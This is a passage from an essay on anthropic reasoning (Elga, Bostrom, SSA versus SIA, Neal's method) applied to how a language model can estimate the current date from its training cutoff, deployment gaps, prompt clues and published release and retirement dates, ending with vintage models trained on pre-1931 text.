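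Elga supports the principle with a thought experiment about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers make an exact duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. Al wakes unsure which of the two he is, and he should give heads a probability of 10%. Learning that he is Al would not change this. Elga argues that the probability should also stay at 10% if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. That happens only if Al considered himself equally likely to be either man. If he had thought himself twice as likely to be Al as the duplicate, this information would have raised the probability of heads to about 18%.

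The disputed step is the claim that the last piece of information leaves the probability of heads at 10%. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has exactly that information, and Elga holds that he has learned nothing about the coin. A critic could answer that the person who wakes remembers being Al, which should make him more confident that he is Al, and so that the coin landed heads. This objection is weaker for identical runs, because neither is the original and neither has a memory that fits one date better than the other.

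Weatherson (2005) objects more generally, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. The odds are known under risk, as with a fair coin, but not under uncertainty, and having no reason to prefer one of two possibilities is not the same as knowing that they are equally likely. For runs, the weights at least correspond to real numbers, since the developer could count how often the question arrived each year. But those numbers are seldom available to a run, and they can't be derived from Elga's principle.

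It also doesn't settle the retirement example. Elga rejects the claim that indistinguishable situations in different possible worlds deserve equal probability, since that would make it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat. His principle sets the odds of year 1 to year 2 at one to three if the developer keeps the model. It doesn't determine how much probability to give that world compared with the one in which the developer retires the model, and SSA and SIA disagree about that.

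### The Doomsday argument

SSA raised the probability of early retirement from 0.5 to 0.8, and the Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the human species. In Bostrom's version, either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Suppose that ordinary evidence about things like wars and asteroids gives the smaller total a probability of 5%. Someone alive at the start of this century is roughly the 60 billionth human. If she reasons as though she were picked at random from all humans who will ever live, her chance of having her exact place in the birth order is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger. Her place is therefore a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, which raises that total's probability from 5% to about 98%.

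Drawing a ball from an urn works the same way. If an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, and someone draws number 7, the urn almost certainly holds ten. The Doomsday argument treats a person's place in history as the number on the ball.

SIA cancels this effect exactly. It first multiplies the odds of the larger total relative to the smaller one by a thousand, because the larger total contains a thousand times as many people. Updating on birth order then divides those odds by a thousand. The probability of the smaller total ends at 5%, just as the probability of early retirement ended at 0.5.

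Bostrom identified a weak point in the argument as it applies to humans. SSA's defenders often start with what someone would have believed before learning where she was, and then update. But it is hard to describe a person who knows the risks facing humanity and has no idea of her own place in human history. This difficulty doesn't arise for an undated run, which can have full information about the developer's plans without the year. The next line of the prompt can then supply the year. Suppose the undated run gives year 1 a probability of 0.625, divided between early and later retirement as SSA divides it. Once it is told that it is year 1, it must give early retirement a probability of 0.8, unless it rejects the earlier numbers or the ordinary rule for updating.

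The 0.8 looks worse if the developer will decide by tossing a fair coin at the end of year 1. A run that knows the date, the plan and that the coin is fair would still give retirement a probability of 0.8. In a more extreme case from Bostrom, Joe, the only observer who has ever existed, builds a device that has a 10% chance of producing a zero and will create ten thousand clones of him if it produces anything else. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9% confident of a zero, because otherwise he would be the first of 10,001 people. Bostrom argued that this doesn't strictly contradict the physics, since Joe has information about his own position that the physical odds leave out, but he called the result deeply counterintuitive and went on to look for a theory that avoids it.

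In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, Steve Phelps (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 what it could infer from its own existence, and the model applied the Doomsday argument to itself. It replied that it seemed to belong to the first decade of capable language models, not the millionth. Under SSA, it said, this is mild evidence that either few more such systems will run or the growth of computing power will hit limits sooner than people expect. It added that it found the argument suspect.

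SSA supports the inference that few systems will follow, provided that later systems belong to the reference class, and this evidence can be strong. Suppose there will be either 1,000 such systems or a million, with equal probability, and that this one is among the first 1,000. SSA then gives the smaller number a probability of 99.9%, while SIA leaves it at 50%. Calling the evidence "mild" might suit a reasoner who doubts that SSA is the right rule, but not one who applies SSA to numbers as large as those in the model's output.

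The answer also depends on whether the model counts runs or systems as members of the class. If it counts runs, SSA weighs against a future with only five more systems that handle trillions of runs each, but it hardly does so if the model counts systems. The claim about computing power is weaker, because SSA favours it only to the extent that it means fewer members, and if progress stalled, developers might well run existing models for longer and more often. The model also knows only that its training came early, so a run of Claude Opus 4.7 in 2040 could give the same answer when many later systems already existed. The exchange shows that a model can apply a published argument to its own case, but it adds no evidence that the argument is sound.

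### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed their theories of everything to two. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists think the theories equally plausible and are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

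Adding the Doomsday argument doesn't help the philosopher, because it cancels SIA's preference only for someone who knows her place in the order of all observers. Nobody knows her place if there may be countless other inhabited planets. Bostrom also points out that under SIA, anyone who gives some probability to a universe with infinitely many observers must be certain that it exists. He thinks SIA wrongly treats existence as a prize in a draw. A person could never find out that she had lost the draw, so she shouldn't be surprised that she won.

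A defender of SIA can reply that the philosopher would usually be right, because if there were many universes, half of each kind, nearly all observers would live in the crowded ones. But this assumes that both kinds exist, and the physicists are asking which one of the two does. The reply suits language models better, because many models with long and short service lives do exist together.

Another possible reply is that SIA doesn't fix prior probabilities, so anyone who finds enormous universes extravagant can assign them lower ones. But to avoid the philosopher's conclusion, the reduction would have to match the number of observers exactly, which would turn SIA back into SSA and bring back the Doomsday argument.

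SIA's defenders can also point out that SSA is presumptuous. Under SSA, Joe overrules quantum physics without doing an experiment, and anyone who accepts the Doomsday argument overrules estimates of the risk from asteroids. This seems to me the strongest reply, but it shows only that both rules have strange consequences, and Bostrom was unwilling to accept either set.

The objection is weaker in the retirement example. For the undated run, SIA gives a probability of 0.8 that the developer keeps the model, but that figure comes from known odds and a finite number of runs. Calculating it doesn't require comparing theories of the universe or dealing with infinite totals.

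### Conditioning on everything except "now"

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal proposes a way to do without both rules. He argues that a reasoner should use all its evidence, including every detail of its memories, but state it without words such as "I" and "now". Beauty's evidence would be that someone wakes in this experiment with exactly these memories and sensations. She then asks how probable such a person's existence is under each hypothesis, and updates in the ordinary way.

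Human memories are so detailed that any given person is very unlikely to have a particular set of them. Doubling the number of people almost doubles the probability that someone has that set. Neal's method therefore usually gives the same results as SIA, without needing a reference class or a special assumption about random sampling.

A run's evidence may be only a few words long, and then the results can be different. If each run has a chance *p* of receiving a particular prompt, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *N* runs receives it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the retirement example, before the run learns the date, this gives:

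| Chance that a given run has this exact prompt | Such a run exists if the model is retired early | Such a run exists if it is kept | Probability of early retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |
| One in 100 million | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| One in a million | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.50 |

A long prompt full of personal details leads to the same answer as SIA, while "What year is it?" leaves the developer's odds unchanged, as SSA does before the run is given the date. Adding a long random session number to the question therefore lowers the probability of early retirement from 0.5 to 0.2, which is odd because the number has nothing to do with retirement.

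Short prompts create a more serious problem. Suppose one run in 1,000 would receive a certain brief question if a war had broken out, and one in a million would receive it otherwise. Receiving the question is good evidence of war. But among 100 million runs, some run will almost certainly receive it either way, so the fact that such a run exists is almost no evidence. SSA and SIA both correctly multiply the odds of war by a thousand. Bostrom used a similar argument from cosmology to show why something like SSA is necessary. In a big enough universe, each possible temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang will be observed by somebody, if only through malfunction or illusion. Astronomers can learn from their measurements only if they consider how common such observations would be.

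Neal's method is attractive for people and for runs with long, distinctive prompts, but it is a poor guide for a run that has to estimate the date from a short, common question. Such a run also needs something like Elga's principle to divide its probability among identical runs on different dates, because it can't tell which one it is just from knowing that they exist.

### Which runs belong to the class

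The retirement example counted only the model's own runs. SSA gives different answers if the reference class is larger. Suppose it also includes 900 million runs of other models, which happen whatever the developer does. For a run that knows which model it belongs to but not the date, SSA then gives year 1 a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.625. If the run learns that it is year 1, SSA gives early retirement a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.8. Both answers are much closer to SIA's 0.4 and 0.5.

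The two rules give the same answers if retiring the model moves its users to a successor that handles the 300 million runs of year 2, and the class includes the runs of both models. The class then has 400 million members whatever the developer decides, and SSA gives 0.4 and 0.5, because being a run of this model is now evidence that the model has many runs. Bostrom makes the same point about nationality. Someone who didn't know whether Sweden or the United States had more people would have some evidence for Sweden if he learned he was Swedish.

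Since retirement often does send users to a newer model, a run that counts other models in its class risks little by using SIA to estimate the date. It is less clear whether it should count them. Bostrom shows that a class can be too wide or too narrow. He imagines a machine that always creates a man in one room and, if a coin lands heads, puts either another man or a rock in a second room. If the machine would add a man, SSA tells the man who finds himself in the first room to give heads 1/3. If it would add a rock, he should give heads 1/2, because he could never have been the rock, so a class that included rocks would be too wide. A class of everyone born on or after the day you were born would be too narrow, since you would be among its earliest members and would have to expect humanity to end very soon.

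Leslie thought that people could choose the class to suit their question, as long as they adjusted their starting probabilities to match. Bostrom replied with an example in which the human species and the people who know who discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment. If someone estimates the probability that this will happen before 2100, she gets one answer by counting herself among all humans and another by counting herself among the people who know who made the discovery. Both answers concern the same event and start from the same evidence, so they can't both be right. Bostrom eventually concluded that choosing a class involves some subjective judgment, and that one person may reasonably use different classes at different times.

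Some disputes that seem to be about the reference class are really about evidence. Phelps also asked Claude Opus 4.7 how probable it was that their conversation was a test. It calculated 0.999 from a guess that testers send such questions about a thousand times as often as ordinary users do. It then wrote that this was the wrong reference class, because the prompt also contained months of consistent personal files that a tester would rarely bother to invent, and lowered the figure to between 0.45 and 0.55. But the files are evidence, and the calculation can include them without changing the class. It can start with all the runs that received the question and then count how many of them also had such files. When the total number of runs is known, this gives the same answer as starting with the narrower class.

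Bostrom excluded rocks from the reference class but left superintelligent computers as a borderline case. An unconscious system might seem to belong with the rocks, but his two reasons for excluding them don't clearly apply to it. The first is that a rock can't make a bet or be wrong, whereas a run can be wrong about the year. The second is that nobody could be unsure whether he was the man or the rock. It is less clear how this applies to a run, because if a run has no experience, being unsure which run it is may not feel like anything. Elga's definition of similarity has the same difficulty, because it refers to experiences that feel the same. Phelps defines an observer more broadly, as anything that can ask questions about its own situation and take its own properties into account.

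Phelps's definition seems good enough for estimating the date. It can rain on 70% of the days when a weather program gives a 70% chance of rain, whether or not the program experiences anything, and a model's probabilities for the year can be accurate in the same sense. Consciousness matters more for a human who uses SSA. Being a human rather than a run is evidence against a future with trillions of unconscious runs only if she includes such runs in her reference class. A run that compares itself only with other runs of the same weights can avoid the issue, since presumably either all of them are conscious or none are.

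## Estimating the date from the end of the training data

A model with no date in its prompt can still estimate the date by working forward from the end of its training data. Developers usually release a model some months after its data ends, and people then use it for a year or more. These two periods limit the deployment gap, which is the time between the end of the data and the moment the model is used. The most likely dates within those limits depend on how heavily people use the model at different times after its release.

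### Use and fit

Since a run should count itself only among runs with the same prompt, the probability of a date is proportional to the product of two numbers:

- **Use:** how many runs the model has on that date
- **Fit:** the fraction of those runs that have this prompt

To get probabilities, one multiplies use by fit for every possible date and divides each result by the total.

Suppose a model has 10 million runs in March and 5 million in September. A question about a certain storm appears in one in 1,000 of the March runs and one in 250 of the September runs, which is 10,000 runs in March and 20,000 in September. When the model receives this question, it should consider September twice as likely as March, even though it has half as many runs in September.

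A model never has figures this exact, so it has to estimate roughly how well the prompt fits each date. The question "What year is it?" with no other context probably fits every date about equally well, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on how much the model is used at each date.

### A model with 18 months of service

A model much like Claude Fable 5 might have training data that end with January 2026. If the developer releases the model at the end of June 2026 and withdraws it 18 months later, at the end of December 2027, the deployment gap grows from 5 months on the first day of service to 23 on the last. If use is spread evenly over those 18 months, the mean gap is 14 months, and the average date of a run is the end of March 2027. The gap is more than 12 months during the last 11 months of service, so the chance that a random run falls in that period is 11 ÷ 18, or 61%.

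If use rises steadily from zero over the 18-month service period, the average run comes two-thirds of the way through, 12 months after release, so the mean gap is 17 months. Runs with a gap of 12 months or less fall in the first seven months. On a graph of use, which is a triangle, those months form a smaller triangle of the same shape with (7 ÷ 18)², or 15%, of the area. The other 85% of runs have a gap of more than 12 months. If use instead falls steadily to zero, the average run comes one-third of the way through, so the mean gap is 11 months, and (11 ÷ 18)², or 37%, of runs have a gap of more than 12 months.

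| Use over the 18 months | Mean gap | Chance that the gap exceeds 12 months | Chance that it is still 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 14 months | 61% | 33% |
| Rising steadily from zero | 17 months | 85% | 11% |
| Falling steadily to zero | 11 months | 37% | 56% |
| Rising for 6 months, then falling for 12 | 13 months | 56% | 33% |

The last pattern is perhaps the most realistic for a chatbot, since people take time to adopt a new model and then leave it for a better one. This is a guess, because developers don't generally publish monthly usage figures for each model. Runs without a date may follow a different pattern. Chat apps often put the date in the prompt, so an undated run is more likely to come from another company's program. That company may leave a working program alone until the model's retirement forces a change, which would keep use high until the end.

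These figures also assume that the length of service is known. If it isn't, SIA gives the longer possibilities more weight than SSA does, so it favours later dates.

### Why the release date is a bad guess

A model should guess a date later than its release, because public use begins at release and nearly every run comes after that day. If use is spread evenly over time, only 6% of the runs in the example take place in the first month. If use is highest on release day and falls from then on, the figure is 11%. The release date is then the single most likely day, but the average run comes six months after it.

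The release date is more useful as a lower limit. It rules out all earlier dates except those when the developer was testing the model. A model has to estimate even this limit, because it is usually released after its training data ends.

The choice affects the year as well as the month. In the example, the training data end in 2026 and the model is released the same year. If use is spread evenly over time, 2027 is still twice as likely as 2026, so a model that has to give one year should answer 2027.

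### What the prompt adds

A small clue can change these figures a great deal. Suppose the user opens with "Happy New Year", and that one in 100 messages does so in January but only one in 10,000 in any other month. The service period contains only one January, that of 2027, so a clue about the month also helps identify the year. If use is spread evenly over the period, the greeting raises the probability that it is January 2027 from 1 in 18 to 100 in 117, or 85%.

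A lack of unfamiliar references is also evidence about the date. A long email thread from 2027 is likely to mention some person, product or event unfamiliar to the model, and a thread from soon after the cutoff is less likely to. Suppose the chance that such a thread contains nothing unfamiliar halves with every six months since the cutoff. If use is spread evenly over time, finding nothing unfamiliar lowers the mean gap since the cutoff from 14 months to 11, and the chance that the gap exceeds 12 months from 61% to 37%. Even a completely familiar thread can't bring the estimate back to the cutoff, because the model wasn't in public use then.

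### Correcting a misplaced cutoff

All these gaps start from the real cutoff, but models often place their own too early, so the estimate needs a correction:

estimated date = cutoff the model would state + typical error + mean deployment gap

In the figures that Pęzik and colleagues collected, 23 models have a published cutoff, and the median difference between the developer's date and the model's own is nine months. The average is about a year because a few models were very far off.

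Suppose the model in the example thinks its data end with April 2025, nine months too early. If it adds 14 months, it gets the end of June 2026, its first day of service. Adding the nine months as well gives the end of March 2027, the right average.

The correction can also make an estimate worse. Six of the 23 models stated their cutoff correctly, so adding nine months would have made their estimates nine months late. A model can reduce this risk by checking its stated cutoff against the latest events it can describe in detail. If it would say April 2025 but can recount the news of that September, the stated date is too early. It should also skip the correction when the prompt supplies the real cutoff. The 23 models all came out by 2025, so newer ones may have a different typical error.

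### Published dates

The example's five months before release and 18 months of service are realistic, although individual models vary widely. The table shows five models with dates for all three events. The service dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and similar lists from OpenAI and Google. The cutoffs for the newer Claude models come from two versions of Anthropic's help page, the earlier of which gave March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4. Pęzik and colleagues list the developers' cutoffs for the GPT and Gemini models.

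| Model | Data end | Release | End of service | Cutoff to release | Service | Mean gap with even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 6 months | 22 months | 17 months |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | August 2024 | January 2027 | 10 months | 29 months | 25 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | February 2025 | June 2026 | 7 months | 16 months | 15 months |
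| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 2 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months | 9 months |

On average, these models came out a little over five months after their data ended and stayed in service for about 19 months. These figures are close to those in the example, but five models are a small sample, and GPT-4o raises the average considerably. If use is spread evenly over a model's time in service, the chance that it is being used more than 12 months after its data ended is about 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 94% for GPT-4o. If a model has information about which company made it, it should therefore give more weight to how soon that company usually releases its models and how long it keeps them in service.

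Google kept most of its earlier Gemini models in service for 12 to 16 months. The independent page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives that model a longer service period of over 17 months, from its release on 17 June 2025 to its shutdown on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's list gives about 16 months for GPT-5 and exactly 21 for GPT-4.1.

Anthropic has been releasing models sooner after their training data end. The wait was about five months for Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half for Opus 4.7, and about two for Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives May 2026 as the end of Opus 5's data. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 also give a wait of about two months. A new Claude model that learned the usual wait from older examples would therefore place its own release too late. Google, however, released Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 months after its stated cutoff.

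Retirement doesn't always end a model's use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of its website could keep using the model and developers could request access. Anthropic's help page still listed the model in June 2026, when a run would have had a deployment gap about twice the mean in the table.

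Other models also stay in use after their official retirement. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their services, and OpenAI sometimes sells continued access after a shutdown. Anyone with a copy of an open-weights model can run it for as long as they like.

A few very late runs raise the mean much more than the median. Suppose 95% of a model's runs follow the even pattern in the example and the other 5% have an average gap of five years. The mean gap rises from 14 months to more than 16, but the median rises by only about half a month. The median is therefore a safer single guess, as long as the model leaves some probability for dates many years later.

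### No news of a successor

A person who has never heard of a newer version of her phone has some reason to think hers is the latest, because she would probably have seen an advertisement for a newer one. A language model can't reason this way about itself. Its training text was written before the model existed, so the text rarely mentions the model by name and almost never describes its release or its successors. This information would be just as absent ten years after the model's release as on release day, so its absence isn't evidence about the date.

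The same is true of recent news about related models. In August, Willison (2026) quoted part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions Anthropic places before a user's message. According to the prompt, Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt adds that these events came after the training data, so this notice is the model's only source of information about them. Both events happened before Opus 5 was released, but without the notice it would have had no information about them even on its first day.

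A model's name may still appear in its training data if the developer announces it early or someone leaks it, and post-training often teaches a model its name. But the model can't infer from this how long ago it was released. The absence of unfamiliar systems is more informative in a prompt, because the prompt comes from the time of use. If a user pastes in a long comparison of the latest AI systems and the model recognizes all of them, that is evidence for an early date.

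A model that ignores this selection effect will tend to assume that the newest system it knows about is the newest in existence. For Claude Fable 5, that assumption would soon be wrong. Anthropic's retirement list sets each current model's earliest retirement date about a year after its release, so we can infer release dates from it. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 10 weeks after that. If Fable 5 is used evenly for exactly a year, it will be the newest model in its line for only 23% of its runs.

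OpenAI has moved at a similar pace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed less than seven months later, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes.

### What else will have changed

A model can use its estimate of how long ago its training data ended to judge how much of its other knowledge is out of date. It should expect that there are newer AI systems than any it knows, including some from its own developer. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended four models in October 2026: Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. None had come out when Fable 5's data ended, so Fable 5 could not correctly tell a user from memory which Claude model to choose or what it cost.

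If government ministers stay for four years on average and leave at a constant rate, about a quarter of those in office when the training data ends will have left by the time of a typical run in the example. Given a list of 20 ministers, the model should expect about five names to be wrong, even though each name is more likely to be right than wrong. It can be more exact about scheduled changes. The example model's training data would include the date of the 2026 United States congressional election, 3 November. If its use is spread evenly over time, 77% of its runs come after that date, so it should normally treat the election as past and say that it doesn't know who won.

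Prices will usually be somewhat higher. At 3% inflation, they rise by an average of about 3.5% over 14 months, though the price of a particular product may have fallen or changed far more.

Software changes can make a model's code fail altogether. Programs that call language models have often set the "temperature", a number that controls how random the output is. Anthropic removed this setting in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, which now returns an error if a program sends it. A model with a cutoff of January 2026 may well include the setting in its code because earlier programs often did. The request will also fail if the code names a model that Anthropic has retired, such as Claude Haiku 3.

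Rules also change, and mistakes about them are harder to notice. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Its answer relied on older, less protective American limits. It did not mention that 15 had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, or indicate that its information might be out of date. The model's training data ended too early to include the new limit, but the answer could have warned that workplace limits might have changed since then.

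### The conversation as the only sample

Models can infer facts about the present when asked, but many of these inferences only repeat the prompt. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (May 2026), Phelps told several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training cutoff. The models had to infer specific facts about that world, cite their evidence and state their confidence. They also had to label each inference as ordinary or "anthropic", meaning that it depended on their own status as observers. Phelps used the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, and also ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model see details of the user's computer.

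All the models had the date, 9 May 2026, in their prompts, so the experiment did not test whether they could estimate it. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, listed 40 inferences. The one it was most confident about, that the system gave the date as 9 May 2026, restated the prompt, as did its claims that some plans carried advertisements and that the user was probably in London. Claude Code calculated that about four months had passed since its cutoff by subtracting one date in its prompt from another.

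The location shows why a restatement can be less reliable than it looks. Two of the prompts put Phelps in or near London, while Gemini's put him in Loughborough, about 100 miles away. If both locations were meant to describe where he was that day, at least one was probably wrong, and a model given only one of them could not detect the discrepancy.

Claude Code made a better inference. It noticed that the user's computer was running version 7.0 of the Linux operating system and remembered the version at its cutoff as roughly 6.13. It concluded with medium confidence that Linux had reached version 7, but recognized that the number might come from a customized version and identified this conclusion as the one most worth checking. Dating a run requires combining new information in the prompt with knowledge from training, as Claude Code did here.

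Claude Code could even have estimated the date from the version number. Linux 6.13 came out in January 2025, and new versions follow every nine or ten weeks. If 7.0 comes after 6.19, as 6.0 came after 5.19, it is seven versions later than 6.13, so its release would fall around April or May 2026. That would have been a good estimate of the earliest likely date. But Claude Code described 6.13 as roughly the version at its cutoff, which was January 2026. Counting seven versions from there gives the spring of 2027, about a year too late. So a model with out-of-date knowledge of the last months before its cutoff can also estimate too late a date, if it knows its cutoff but treats an old fact as current at that time.

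Some of the other inferences were weaker:

- **Its own name:** Claude Code claimed that its training data could not, by definition, have contained its released model name. This is nearly right for text collected before the release, but a name can leak early or enter during post-training. Even if the claim is true, it only shows that the run comes after the name was chosen.
- **No Claude 5 yet:** Claude Code inferred this from an instruction that called Claude 4 the most recent family, and noted that the wording might be out of date. The conclusion was reasonable in May, but the same words would have been misleading after Fable 5 came out on 9 June. An instruction reflects when somebody wrote it, which may be long before the run.
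- **A closed helpline:** On its website, Claude Opus 4.7 inferred from its instructions that an American eating-disorder helpline had shut down. That happened in 2023, well within its training data, so it revealed nothing about the period after the cutoff.
- **Working infrastructure:** Gemini 3.1 Pro was 99% confident that the world's power grids and internet were working, because it was running and had a timestamp. It then chose this as the claim it most wanted to verify, since one working server says little about the rest of the world.

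Phelps published one transcript for each setup, so the results don't show how often a model would reason this way. He also acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that the models described their hidden instructions accurately. His request told them to commit to specific claims, which may have encouraged weak ones. The two Claude transcripts came from the same weights but had very little in common, so a model's conclusions in this experiment depended heavily on its prompt. The labels were also unreliable, since the Claude Code transcript includes one inference twice and marks it ordinary the first time and anthropic the second.

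A direct test of date estimation would remove the date, keep clues such as the Linux version, and check whether changing the version number moves a model's estimate by the right amount.

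## What a model trained on pre-1931 text can infer from being a machine

Adding a typical deployment gap to the training cutoff does not work for a vintage model. If a model whose text stops at the end of 1930 added the 14 months from the earlier example, it would estimate that the present is early 1932, about 94 years too early for a conversation in 2026. It needs other evidence that far more time has passed. It could use the fact that it is a machine that can hold a conversation, which nobody could have built in 1930.

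### Vintage models

In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans made the case for models trained only on text from before a chosen date. A cutoff of 2019 is fairly easy, but 1900 or AD 200 is much harder because there is less text and later information gets into the data. Evans wanted the models partly for testing. Researchers could check how well a model with a 2019 cutoff would have forecast the first year of the pandemic, or whether a model with text up to 1989 can reinvent the web. The models would also allow a kind of time travel, such as a conversation with a voice from 1700.

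A team of economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B to study how people thought before they knew what was coming. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget the war that followed. Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion weights each, trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). According to a summary on daily.dev, their cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The team used only text from before each model's cutoff, for fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

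In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They want to find out how well a model can forecast events or arrive at inventions it has never read about, and how much of what researchers know about language models applies only to those trained on web text.

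Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse in three steps. First they fine-tuned it on pairs of requests and responses made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had it answer new requests and trained it towards the answers that a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that using modern models in training brings in modern habits. After the second step, an earlier version with 7 billion weights wrote in numbered lists, like a web article.

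Other vintage models have followed. In June, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues released TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They kept modern language out of its conversational training more strictly, accepting a response only if all its words, apart from a short list like "the" and "this", came from the historical passage it was based on. In October, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) described models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) described similar work in Classical Chinese. But talkie still seems to be the largest. Its developers hoped to release a much bigger successor in the summer of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early October.

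### The argument and its model in physics

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. I am a machine that holds conversations.
2. Nobody could build such a machine in 1930 or earlier.
3. So it is later than 1930.

If both premises hold, the model can rule out that the present is about 1930. A model cannot run before such machines exist, so no clue in the prompt can make those earlier dates probable. The argument does not help an assistant with a cutoff of January 2026, because its training text describes many conversing machines from before that date.

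Physics has a well-known argument of the same form. In the 1930s Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers nearly match. One is the age of the universe, measured in the time light takes to cross an electron. The other is the ratio of the electrical to the gravitational attraction between a proton and an electron. Each is roughly a one followed by 39 or 40 zeros. Dirac thought the match was too close to be chance. He suggested that it holds at all times, which would require gravity to weaken as the universe ages.

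Robert Dicke replied in 1961 that physicists could measure the age of the universe only during a limited part of its history. Living bodies need carbon and other elements that stars make and scatter when they die, so physicists could not exist until at least one generation of stars had died. They also need a star that is still shining, so they cannot live long after most stars have burned out. Because of how a star's lifetime depends on the strength of gravity, anyone alive between those limits would find Dirac's two numbers close together, even if gravity never changed.

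A vintage model can reason as Dicke did, using the time engineers need to build a machine that converses instead of the time stars need to make carbon. Physics told Dicke roughly how long stars take, but a model with 1930 knowledge can only guess how long engineers will take. The death of the stars also gave Dicke a latest date. Nothing comparable stops people from running an old model, so the model can infer an earliest date for the present but not a latest one.

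A machine whose text ends in 1930 was probably built later than 1931 or 1932, even though builders normally use the newest text they can get. That habit matters only if a builder at that time could have succeeded. Suppose that, judging from 1930 knowledge, the chance of this is one in 1,000, and the chance that such machines first appear at some later time is 60%. If each history would contain the same number of runs with text ending in 1930, the later one is 600 times as probable under SIA. Even if the early machine would have had a hundred times as many runs, the odds would still be six to one in favour of a later date.

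### Whether a vintage model would accept that it is a machine

The first premise is true of every vintage model, but it may not appear in the model's output. Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a Ukrainian news report, cites David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, as saying that the model has no idea what a language model is. Almost every "I" in its training text refers to a person, such as a letter writer, a court witness or a novel's narrator.

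Even a modern model doesn't use "I" for one fixed speaker. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one such model, when asked whether it was conscious, denied it 23 times out of 25, usually in the stock phrases of an AI assistant. When asked to write a diary, it wrote as a person would. The paper argues that in both cases "I" refers to whichever speaker the context makes most likely, not to the model. A modern model has at least been trained on many transcripts in which the speaker is an AI system, while text from before 1931 contains none.

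In the forum post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model replied that it was a man of Scottish descent on his father's side, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton, who had studied law. This is weak evidence that talkie takes itself for a man, since the question asked for human terms. The birthplace, birth year, university and legal studies also match those of the American president Woodrow Wilson. The model was probably assembling a likely biography from the many in its training data.

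An operator can tell the model in the prompt that it is a machine, but would have to word this carefully. In 1930 a "talking machine" was a gramophone, and a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had made "robot" a familiar word in the 1920s, and in 1928 a metal man called Eric gave the opening speech at an exhibition in London. A model told only that it is a machine that talks could assume it is something similar and see no conflict with the year being 1930. The prompt would have to add that the machine composes its own answers to questions nobody has prepared it for. It would also have to rule out a hidden human operator, since a person hidden inside had controlled the most famous chess-playing automaton of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

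The model doesn't have to be certain that it is such a machine. If it assigns a 70% probability to being one and accepts the second premise, it should be at least 70% confident that the year is after 1930. A mind with no way of telling whether it is a machine faces a different problem.

### The character's date and the computer's date

Some of the difficulty comes from treating two dates as one. A chat model writes the lines of a character, or persona, which can have its own date. The other date is when a computer runs the model's weights. If a user in 2026 asks talkie to speak as a lawyer in 1912, "It is 1912" is correct for the lawyer but 114 years off for the computer. Novelists can likewise write "today" in a character's speech to mean a day in 1912 while still knowing the actual date.

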